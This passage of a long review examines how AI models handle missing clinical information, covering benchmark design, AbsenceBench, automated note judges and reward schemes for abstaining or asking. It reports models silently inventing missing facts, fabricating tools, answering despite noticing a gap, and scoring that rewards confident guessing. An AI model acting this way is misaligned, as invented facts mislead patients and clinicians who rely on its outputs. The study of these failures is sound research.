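| Ask for the pulse whenever the field is blank | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Check whether there is a foot, then ask if the pulse is missing | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The model that reads blanks as normal would score 50%, and the one that always answers "unknown" would score 25%. If a model earns a point only for getting all four versions of a case right, the first three strategies all score zero. CROWN-QA's matched pairs also catch both kinds of error, but they have no inapplicable version.

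In the version where the left pulse wasn't measured, the grader should accept a provisional answer that a sensible nurse might write, such as "category 1 for now, but someone should feel for the left pulse before she leaves". "Category 1" on its own is wrong, even if the pulse later turns out to be normal.

A model could still pass by learning that every blank in the test matters. To prevent this, the designers can add a version in which an unimportant field, such as the patient's telephone number, is blank. The model should answer that version without asking for the number. The designers should also vary how the blank looks (a null, an empty text field, a zero or a missing line) and how they word the question. In Vohra's experiment, changing "mole" to "lesion" hid Claude's invented melanomas.

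The four versions are equally common in this test but not in a clinic. The results show which errors a model makes. To estimate how many patients those errors would affect, a hospital would have to combine the results with how often information is blank in its own records.

### A test that leaked through its own blanks

A test that requires the model to request information can reveal the answer by leaving some requests unfulfilled. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft ran into this problem with their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which they built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025.

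The model under test starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file, including the diagnosis. The gatekeeper reveals a finding only if the first model asks for it specifically, and does not interpret results.

A published case leaves out many tests a doctor might reasonably order. In early trials, the gatekeeper answered requests for these tests with "Not Available". Nori and colleagues found that this reply revealed which requests would not lead to the diagnosis and discouraged other valid lines of reasoning.

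An invented example shows how strong such a clue can be. Suppose a model has narrowed a case down to two equally likely diseases and orders the test that confirms the first. Published reports of the first disease include that test 95% of the time, and reports of the second include it 20% of the time. The reply "not available" then has a likelihood ratio of

P(not available | first disease) / P(not available | second disease) = 0.05 / 0.80 = 1/16

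and the probability of the first disease falls from 50% to about 6%. The model has almost ruled out a disease without receiving a single fact about the patient. In a hospital, the same reply might only mean that the laboratory doesn't offer the test.

Nori and colleagues therefore changed the gatekeeper so that it invents a realistic result, consistent with the rest of the case, when the source case lacks one. Nothing in the reply shows that the result is invented. In effect, a model with access to the diagnosis imputes the missing result. The benchmark's website, *SDBench*, describes the same arrangement for the version researchers can download.

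Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented. They flagged eight as possibly inappropriate but, after discussing them, concluded that none had revealed the diagnosis. Such a review could still miss a pattern across many replies. For example, if invented results were normal more often than real ones, a model could learn that an abnormal result means it is pursuing the right diagnosis.

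Every specific request in SDBench gets an answer, so the benchmark cannot show how a model handles missing results, which doctors face every day. A model could score very well and still read a blank lactate field as normal.

A benchmark could include missing results without leaking the answer by choosing them at random. For example, the gatekeeper could refuse a random 10% of all requests, whether or not the source case contained the result, and invent any missing results for the rest. "Not available" would then be equally common for every disease, with a likelihood ratio of 1, and the model would have to order another test, wait or decide without the result.

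### What a system can do when it can ask

SDBench does show that AI systems can be very good at getting the information they need. Nori and colleagues built a system for it called MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One doctor lists the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after every finding, and another picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. Of the other three, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one looks for cheaper tests, and one checks the panel's work for consistency.

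In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and got the diagnosis wrong at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO considered poisons available in a hospital from the first round and asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests. The patient admitted swallowing it, a blood test supported the diagnosis, and the total cost was $795. As with the sudden headache, the information was missing because nobody had asked for it.

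Newer results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) adds that physicians without reference materials were right in 22% of the hard cases. Reference materials therefore helped physicians considerably, but closed less than a quarter of the gap between them and MAI-DxO.

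The physicians could also ask questions and order tests, so the difference between 83% and 36% does not measure the value of asking. Some of the difference reflects the models' medical knowledge. The comparison also left out specialists, although hospitals would normally send them such cases.

The 2025 paper shows more clearly what the panel contributes. With a simple prompt that let it ask questions and order tests, o3 was right in 78.6% of cases, at an average cost of $7,850. With the panel and no budget limit, it was right in 81.9%, at an average cost of $4,735. For a strong model, the panel mostly reduced wasteful tests. Weaker models gained more accuracy. Without the panel, some of them considered so few diagnoses that they never ordered the tests that would have confirmed the right one.

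None of the *New England Journal* cases in the 2025 paper involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often MAI-DxO diagnoses a disease that isn't there. On such a test, the only penalty for a system that never accepted a normal finding would be higher testing costs. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the new results also come from a simulation and do not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study with real patients.

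### Finding deleted text

The four-version test produces thousands of written answers, which would take people a long time to read, so developers often have a language model grade them. A grader must notice when an answer fails to ask for the left pulse, so grading also requires spotting something missing.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) used a simple test of whether models can detect missing information. They gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers deleted, then asked the models to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A few lines of ordinary software could solve the task perfectly.

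They scored the answers with F1, which combines recall (the share of the missing lines that the model listed) with precision (the share of the listed lines that really were missing):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that copied out the whole original would have perfect recall but a precision of about 10%, for an F1 of 18%. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%. On the code changes, no model got above 40.0%.

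The models did far better when Fu and colleagues inserted foreign lines into poems instead of deleting lines. The three models they tested both ways scored close to 99.5% with inserted lines, but 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% with deleted lines.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on other parts of its input. For the piece of text it is processing, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*. Every piece of text in the input has a matching list called a key, *k*. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight that piece *j* receives is

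weight of *j* = exp(*q* · *k*ⱼ) / sum of exp(*q* · *k*ᵢ) over all pieces *i*

The model can give a large attention weight to an inserted line because the line has keys, but a deleted line leaves no keys in the copy to attend to. Although the deleted line still has keys in the original document, the model has to establish that nothing in the copy matches them. The attention weights always add up to 1, so attention goes somewhere even when there is no match.

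To test this idea, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The table shows average F1 scores across the three kinds of document.

| Model | Gaps unmarked | Gaps marked "missing line" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 52.1% |

Marking the gaps helped every model, as the attention hypothesis predicts. But a marker also shows where to look, which would make the task easier for a person too, so the result doesn't prove that attention causes the errors. Even with markers, Claude reached only 64.9% on the code changes, so unmarked gaps can't be the only cause.

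The finding supports writing "not examined" in a medical record instead of leaving a field empty, because the entry gives the model text to attend to, whatever the exact mechanism.

All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But later research found the same weakness in harder tasks, where the model has no original to compare with the copy. In 2026, Chen and colleagues found that models acting as reviewers can question only the candidates they can name. The same year, DeLucia and colleagues found that models judging whether medical answers were complete did little better than chance.

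### Automated judges of medical notes

The most detailed of these later studies, by the team that audited AI scribes, examines automated judges. These are language models that read the transcript of a consultation and the scribe's note and flag problems.

Fox and colleagues needed notes that were missing a known fact. They first considered treating clinicians' notes as complete, but an audit found that all 98 usable notes differed from the corresponding transcripts in at least one important way. They therefore had a model list the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and removed one fact at a time. Removing every trace of a fact was difficult because the same fact could appear in several places in a note, and only 71 of 126 attempts passed the team's checks.

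The finished benchmark has 500 pairs of notes. In 298, one note lacks a fact that the other contains, and in the remaining 202, one note has an added or altered fact. Fox and colleagues ran eight versions of a judge on nearly all the pairs. The versions differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a score or a yes-or-no verdict, and whether it ran once or eight times.

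The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge gives the flawed note the worse score, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The eight judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in a hospital, which has only one version of each note and no perfect version to compare it with. The next table shows how often different methods flagged single notes.

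| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight judges that gives a score | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Best of the eight judges that answers yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| List the facts, then check each one in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and check the facts within one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The first two methods barely distinguish flawed notes from clean ones. Rewording the prompt, taking more votes and having software search for a better prompt did not make them usable.

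The last two methods have a model list the facts established in the transcript, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin, and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking whether anything is missing. In the version with separate steps, the model that makes the list is not given the note, so gaps in the note cannot influence the list. The single prompt works only if the model can reason at length, but it costs about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the separate steps.

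Combining the checks by averaging them also hides errors, as it did in the 1,000-case test. Clean notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed notes 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes the average. On a subset of the notes, a threshold on this average caught 7.6% of the flawed ones. Flagging any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%, with the same checks and the same rate of false alarms.

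Both methods still miss most omissions, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a note is complete. A hospital that treated unflagged notes as complete would be mistaking the lack of a flag for a normal finding. Suppose 200 of 1,000 notes have an omission. The separate checks would flag about 49 of them and 21 of the clean notes. Of the roughly 930 notes without a flag, 151 would still have an omission, or 16%, compared with 20% before any check.

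Omissions are especially hard to catch when the fact appears elsewhere in the note. For example, an examination finding may be missing from the examination section but appear in the doctor's reasoning. The separate checks flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single prompt flagged 4. Some of these notes may be adequate, since a reader who reads to the end will find the fact.

The separate checks are also poor at spotting added or altered facts, with a paired discrimination of 0.66, because an invented allergy, for example, does not remove any fact on the list. The single prompt scored 0.98 on such errors, so a hospital that used the separate checks would also need an ordinary judge.

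Human reviewers may not share the judges' blind spot. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians caught a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. The task was different, so the comparison is rough.

The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI. His team designed the separate-step method and built the benchmark in a similar way, and the resemblance could favour the method. They released the note pairs, prompts and judgements. A much simpler fact-checking method with different prompts ranked the pairs about equally well. A physician compared ten disagreements without knowing which method was which and sided with the separate checks every time, but the physician was also a co-author.

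The published thresholds did not carry over to real products. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the separate checks flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which the earlier audit had found no error. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. After Fox and colleagues set a new threshold for the single prompt, those rates fell to 32.2% and 5.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed, but a hospital would still have to calibrate a judge on its own notes before using it.

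Grading the four-version test is easier than grading a scribe because its designers know which entry they changed, so they can give the judge closed questions for each version. When the pulse wasn't measured, the judge checks whether the model asks for it to be checked. When the leg was amputated, the judge checks whether the model states that there is no left foot, and counts any request for a left pulse as an error.

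## Training models to ask for what is missing

A question is worth asking if it lowers the expected loss by more than the harm of asking it. The expected loss of a decision is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a patient with a new headache has a 1% risk of a brain bleed. On an invented scale, the harm is 1,000 for sending someone home with a bleed, 20 for a scan and 1 for a question.

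If a triage model sends the patient home without asking anything, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Scanning her has an expected loss of 20, so sending her home is better. Suppose the pain comes on suddenly in 90% of bleeds and 10% of other headaches. The model can ask the patient whether hers did and order a scan only if she says yes.

| Cost | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The question | | 1.00 |
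| Scans for the 10.8% who say yes | 0.108 × 20 | 2.16 |
| Missed bleeds among those who say no | 0.001 × 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 4.16 |

Asking cuts the expected loss from 10 to about 4.2, including the penalty for asking. Before that penalty, the reduction is 6.84, so asking would be worthwhile even if the penalty were 6.

A model that treats an unmentioned symptom as absent would put the risk at 0.11% and the expected loss of sending the patient home at about 1.1. If patients never volunteer this symptom, the true expected loss is still 10. The model would also have no reason to ask about the onset, because it has already counted the answer as "no".

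A question has value only if an answer could change the decision. With these costs, a scan is worthwhile only when the risk is above 2%. If another symptom occurs in 60% of bleeds and 40% of other headaches, a "yes" raises the risk from 1% to only 1.5%, so the patient goes home whatever the answer, and asking about that symptom alone has no value.

Two such questions can be worth asking together. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that always choosing the single most informative question can be a poor strategy when no one answer is decisive. Suppose that two unrelated symptoms each occur in 70% of bleeds and 36% of other headaches. A model that evaluated one question at a time would ask neither, because one "yes" raises the risk only to 1.9%, just short of the threshold. Two raise it to 3.7%, and asking about the second symptom only after a "yes" to the first lowers the expected loss from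 10 to 9.1, including the penalty for asking the questions.

### Why ordinary training favours assuming

Most tests of language models score each answer as right or wrong. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" or a request for clarification earns none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues conclude in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that abstaining is never the best strategy under such scoring. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

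They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for a guess is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure should abstain.

This would discourage many bad guesses, but it would not make a model ask the headache patient about the onset. If the test question is whether she has a bleed, "no" is right 99% of the time and scores 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.90 points on average. Even at a threshold of 98%, which corresponds to the 2% risk that justifies a scan, "no" still scores 0.50. The penalty affects the choice between answering and abstaining, but asking is better than either. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious.

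Human ratings can push a model in the same direction. A rater who sees only one reply to a message about a headache may well prefer a full list of causes and remedies to a question such as "Did the pain come on suddenly?" The benefit of the question would appear only in the model's next reply.

In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how training only on solvable problems affects models. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They then tested the models on 274 problems that lacked a necessary fact. A response scored 100 if it asked for the fact and 0 if it silently invented one.

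Reinforcement learning on solvable problems lowered Qwen3-8B's average score from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3, while Qwen3-8B's accuracy on complete school maths problems rose from 84% to 94%. Both models had first trained on examples that Tong and colleagues generated, so some of the fall may come from forgetting what they learned. Llama 3.1 8B did not train on these examples first, and its score rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2.

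### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that writing out intermediate steps before answering, as reasoning models do, makes models worse at noticing a missing fact. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give at the prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but does not mention the dog's weight.

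In a comparison of two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where such training concentrates. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left its abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

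The models almost never abstained on questions from MediQ, a 2024 benchmark that withholds parts of a patient's history. All the models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025.

Agents have a similar problem. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) gave models requests that each required one of 296 tools, such as a clock, but withheld that tool. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to report that the necessary tool was unavailable. The table shows how often models instead invented a tool or used the wrong one.

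| Model | Version | No tools | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| | Trained on another model's reasoning | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The Qwen3 comparisons are cleaner because each uses one model with its reasoning switched on or off. Most of the increases in those comparisons are small. Yin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve school maths problems without tools. As its maths improved, it invented tools more often, so overpractising tool use is not the only cause of the problem.

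A hospital agent that invents tools could make up both an allergy query and its result, so it can go wrong even without an empty allergy list. Yin and colleagues tried to correct a model that invented tools in 90.2% of cases where none were provided. Instructing it not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the rate only to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest refusals lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

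### Do newer models still do this?

Studies from 2026 still find the problem in open models. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models from six families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. Although the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning models were better at answering complete questions than at abstaining from incomplete ones. Their ordinary versions were, overall, better at abstaining than at answering.

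Some of the questions came from QuestBench, a 2025 benchmark that helps distinguish the ability to solve a problem from the ability to identify which fact is missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues used the part that pairs each school maths problem with a version that has one quantity removed. If a model solves the complete version but makes up a number for the incomplete one, poor arithmetic does not explain the mistake.

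The two skills are still related. Someone who knows that the dog's dose is 5 mg times its weight in kilograms also knows to ask for the weight, not the age. But no equation lists the facts a doctor needs about a headache. A medical chatbot has to choose what to ask about from hundreds of symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned, which is much harder than finding one missing number.

Tsvilodub and colleagues also analysed 83 people's answers to 24 of the questions. People recognized unanswerable questions well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The models wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, although they needed at most about a quarter of it to identify what was missing.

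In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model noticed missing information separately from how often it abstained. They first trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking with ordinary reinforcement learning on problems with missing facts. Its abstention rate rose from 21.1% to 63.6%, but its reasoning mentioned the gap in 77.8% of cases, so in at least 14% of cases the model noticed the gap and answered anyway.

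According to *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), a two-sentence reminder that the model may abstain can markedly change this behaviour. This suggests some models already have the ability and mainly lack the tendency to use it. But the effect of prompts varies a lot. When Tong and colleagues prompted Qwen3-8B to express its uncertainty, it scored 9.6 on their test, barely above the 8.7 it scored after training on solvable problems.

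There is less evidence on larger models. GPT-5 scored highest of nine widely used models on Tong and colleagues' test, with 20.1 out of 100. Gu and colleagues report that leading models abstained on 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information, though the lowest figure matches that of an older open model. These results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in them.

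### Rewards for stopping

Training can reward a model for noticing missing information only if some training examples have information missing. Pose models lacked such examples until ProPose labelled joints as absent, and Knockout creates them for prediction models by hiding inputs. For language models, researchers usually create them by removing a fact from a complete problem.

Gu and colleagues trained models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. If the model judges it unanswerable, it must stop and abstain. The training rewarded models for following this format and also used the scores below.

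| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete problem | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Problem with a missing fact | Not possible | 0 | +1 |

These scores imply a threshold for abstaining. Let *q* be the probability that a fact is missing, and suppose the model always solves complete problems. Abstaining earns *q* − (1 − *q*) on average and answering earns 1 − *q*, so abstaining is better only if *q* is above two-thirds. After training, the models abstained in nearly every case where they noticed a gap. But the threshold is the same for a maths exercise and a possible brain bleed. With a possible brain bleed, a one-in-three chance that something important is missing would be reason enough to stop.

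Tsvilodub and colleagues instead penalized models for continuing to reason after they had established whether a fact was missing. This raised abstention performance by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%, while the models kept their ability to answer complete questions. Both methods produce a model that stops, which is safer than guessing, but someone would still need to ask the headache patient about the onset.

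### Rewards for asking

Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pause or Fabricate?*, reward a model for what happens after it reports a gap. Their method works as follows:

1. Remove a sentence that contains a number from a maths problem, check that the problem is now unsolvable, and keep the sentence.
2. Mix these problems with an equal number of complete ones.
3. Let the model either solve the problem or report that it has insufficient information.
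4. If it correctly reports a gap, give it the missing sentence and let it continue. Each conversation can have up to four turns.

For an incomplete problem, the reward is

0.3 × (reward for reporting the gap) + 0.7 × (reward for the right final answer)

and the first part halves with every turn the model wastes. If each part is worth at most 1, a model that reports the gap at once and then solves the problem earns 1.0. A model that guesses first earns 0.85, and one that reports the gap but never finds the solution earns 0.3. An unnecessary request on a complete problem costs 2 points, so asking every time is a bad strategy.

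The table compares this method with a simple instruction that information may be missing and with training on examples to imitate.

| Model | Method | Noticed the gap | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | No change | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| | Instruction | 45.7% | 21.0% |
| | Imitation | 64.6% | 31.6% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 90.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No change | 28.0% | 20.6% |
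| | Instruction | 81.5% | 54.9% |
| | Imitation | 90.3% | 62.7% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 88.0% | 73.5% |

Imitation was slightly better at teaching the 3B model to notice gaps, but reinforcement learning was better at teaching it to use the missing fact. Some of the improvement came from better maths, since the trained models also solved more of the problems with nothing missing. In a mixed test, about 96% of the smaller model's reports of a gap were correct, so the improvement did not come from asking all the time.

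The models did not have to ask a good question, however, because the program supplied the right sentence whenever they reported insufficient information. A patient who hears "insufficient information" won't know to describe how the headache began. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the requests.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards a model for the information each question gains and adds a bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous. Using both worked best. With only the information reward, the model asked useful questions but too rarely, and with only the bonus it asked more often but less productively.

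Information gain is a sensible reward, but a question can gain information without lowering the expected loss. For example, asking about a symptom that raises the risk of a bleed from 1% to 1.5% gains some information but doesn't change the decision. The method also relies on a simulated user who cooperates and answers accurately, but real users often don't.

Other researchers reward the properties of a good question directly. *Asking What Matters* (2026) removed details from real reports of software problems and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask for them. After learning from 3,000 examples, the model often asked generic questions or asked about details already in the report. Reinforcement learning then targeted both faults. If a patient described a sudden headache, a doctor's chatbot with these faults might ask when it began and whether it was sudden.

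*Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains one part of a system to decide whether a question about an image needs more context and another part to write the request for it. The second part earns a reward for using words associated with the missing context, such as "country" when the answer depends on the culture. These words are easy to check for, but a model could learn to include the right word in a useless question.

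Tong and colleagues use a wider range of rewards. They generated 120,000 incomplete problems by working out how each fact contributes to the solution and then removing or changing an essential one. In one of their test problems, Olivia answers all ten questions in a contest and scores 29. The original version gives 5 points for a right answer and deducts 2 for a wrong one, so she got 7 right. The incomplete version leaves out both point values. The table applies their rewards to five possible responses.

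| Response | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | "How many points does each answer gain or lose?" | +1.0 |
| Gives a formula | With *a* points gained and *b* lost, (29 + 10*b*)/(*a* + *b*) | +0.6 |
| Abstains | "The problem doesn't give enough information." | +0.3 |
| States an assumption | "Assuming 5 points gained and 2 lost, 7." | −0.3 |
| Invents silently | "7" | −1.0 |

This training raised Qwen3-8B's test score to 51.7, from 8.7 with training on solvable problems alone. Rewarding only "I don't know" raised it to 48.7. A model that refused every problem would score 50, so these results are less impressive than they look. Qwen3-14B did somewhat better, with 57.2 against 49.4. During training, abstention appeared quickly, while asking and giving formulas increased more gradually.

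The test uses the same five categories as the training, which favours this method over the others. In a shorter experiment, raising the share of incomplete problems in the training data from 10% to 50% increased the score on incomplete problems from 28.3 to 53.2 but lowered accuracy on complete school maths problems from 92.5% to 82.1%. Tong and colleagues chose 30% as a compromise.

### Asking patients

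Medical interviews are a harder test than maths problems, and simply telling a model to ask more questions can make it perform worse. Sivanathan and colleagues report that in the MediQ study, prompting models to gather more history lowered diagnostic accuracy by as much as 11.3%. A perfect reasoner could ignore unhelpful replies, so extra information would never make its decisions worse on average. The drop therefore suggests that the models asked poor questions and handled the replies badly.

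*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger experiment, had a better result. It studied 13,917 people who described their symptoms to an AI system in the Fitbit app. The researchers, most of them at Google, randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the system. In the baseline version, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had instructions to stick to health topics and list possible diagnoses, but the user led the conversation. The other four versions questioned the user for several turns.

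These four were on average about 28% more accurate than the baseline. Two of them followed the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the symptom began and what makes it worse, and were right 77.5% of the time. The two that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, but the difference could be due to chance.

A chatbot may therefore not need to work out how useful every question is. A fixed list of questions for headaches would include the onset, so the model would ask about it even if its training had taught it to assume the answer. For rarer complaints, a fixed list may omit the question that matters or become too long to finish. MAI-DxO handles such cases by choosing tests that distinguish between the leading diagnoses.

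Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and physicians reviewed 517 of those cases, so the accuracy figures do not cover all 13,917 people. An answer also counted as correct if the diagnosis was anywhere among the top five, which is weak evidence of whether the system would have sent the right people to hospital. GPT-5.2, for example, usually listed the right diagnosis in Auger and Scott's headache study but sent some emergencies home even when it had a full history.

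SymptomAI also beat clinicians who read the same conversations, but those clinicians could not ask their own questions. The comparison therefore shows how well each side interpreted the answers, but it doesn't show which would have conducted the better interview.

### Needless questions and missing answers

A model that asks too many questions commits under-closure, because it keeps treating a settled matter as open. It can use the loss calculation to decide when to stop. If the headache patient says that the onset was not sudden, her risk is 0.11%. A "yes" to a second, unrelated question that is just as informative would raise her risk only to 1.0%. That is still below the 2% that justifies a scan, so the second question is not worth asking on its own.

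Some patients will not know the answer. If half of them cannot remember how the headache began, and they are as likely to have a bleed as the others, asking lowers the expected loss by only half as much, from 10 to 7.6. The model must then treat "I don't remember" as no information. For a patient with an initial risk of 3%, that means ordering a scan, because the expected loss is 30 if she is sent home and 20 if she is scanned. A model that treats "I don't remember" as "no" would put her risk at 0.34% and send her home.

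Qiu and colleagues tested models with simulated users who gave replies such as "I don't know". A model succeeded if it ended the conversation without inventing the missing fact. Their training raised the smaller model's success rate from 62.5% to 86.7%. The 3B model barely improved, having reached 89.1% without the training. The trained models did much worse when users mixed the right answer with irrelevant chatter, scoring 47.2% and 69.7%.

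An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask. Suppose it sorts messages that patients sent to a clinic after closing time, and one message mentions a headache but not its onset. If the patient's record doesn't mention the onset either, or the search keeps failing, the agent can look elsewhere, such as in a telephone helpline's notes. A search that carries a penalty of 2 and finds the answer for half of patients lowers the expected loss from 10 to 8.6.

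If the search finds nothing, the agent should report what is missing to someone who can call the patient. A nurse who reads "onset not asked, please call" knows what to ask, but she would have no reason to call if the note were only "headache, low risk." If the patient's risk is already high, the agent should alert the doctor on duty rather than wait until morning.

The methods above do not teach most of this. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their models learn to write a question but not to search for the missing fact or hold a longer conversation. Their rewards also rank a stated assumption below a refusal, which suits a maths problem but not every unattended task. A coding agent that needs a date format can reasonably choose one and record the choice, because a programmer can change it later. But if an agent approves penicillin on the stated assumption that the patient has no allergy,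 the patient may receive the drug before anyone can correct a mistake.
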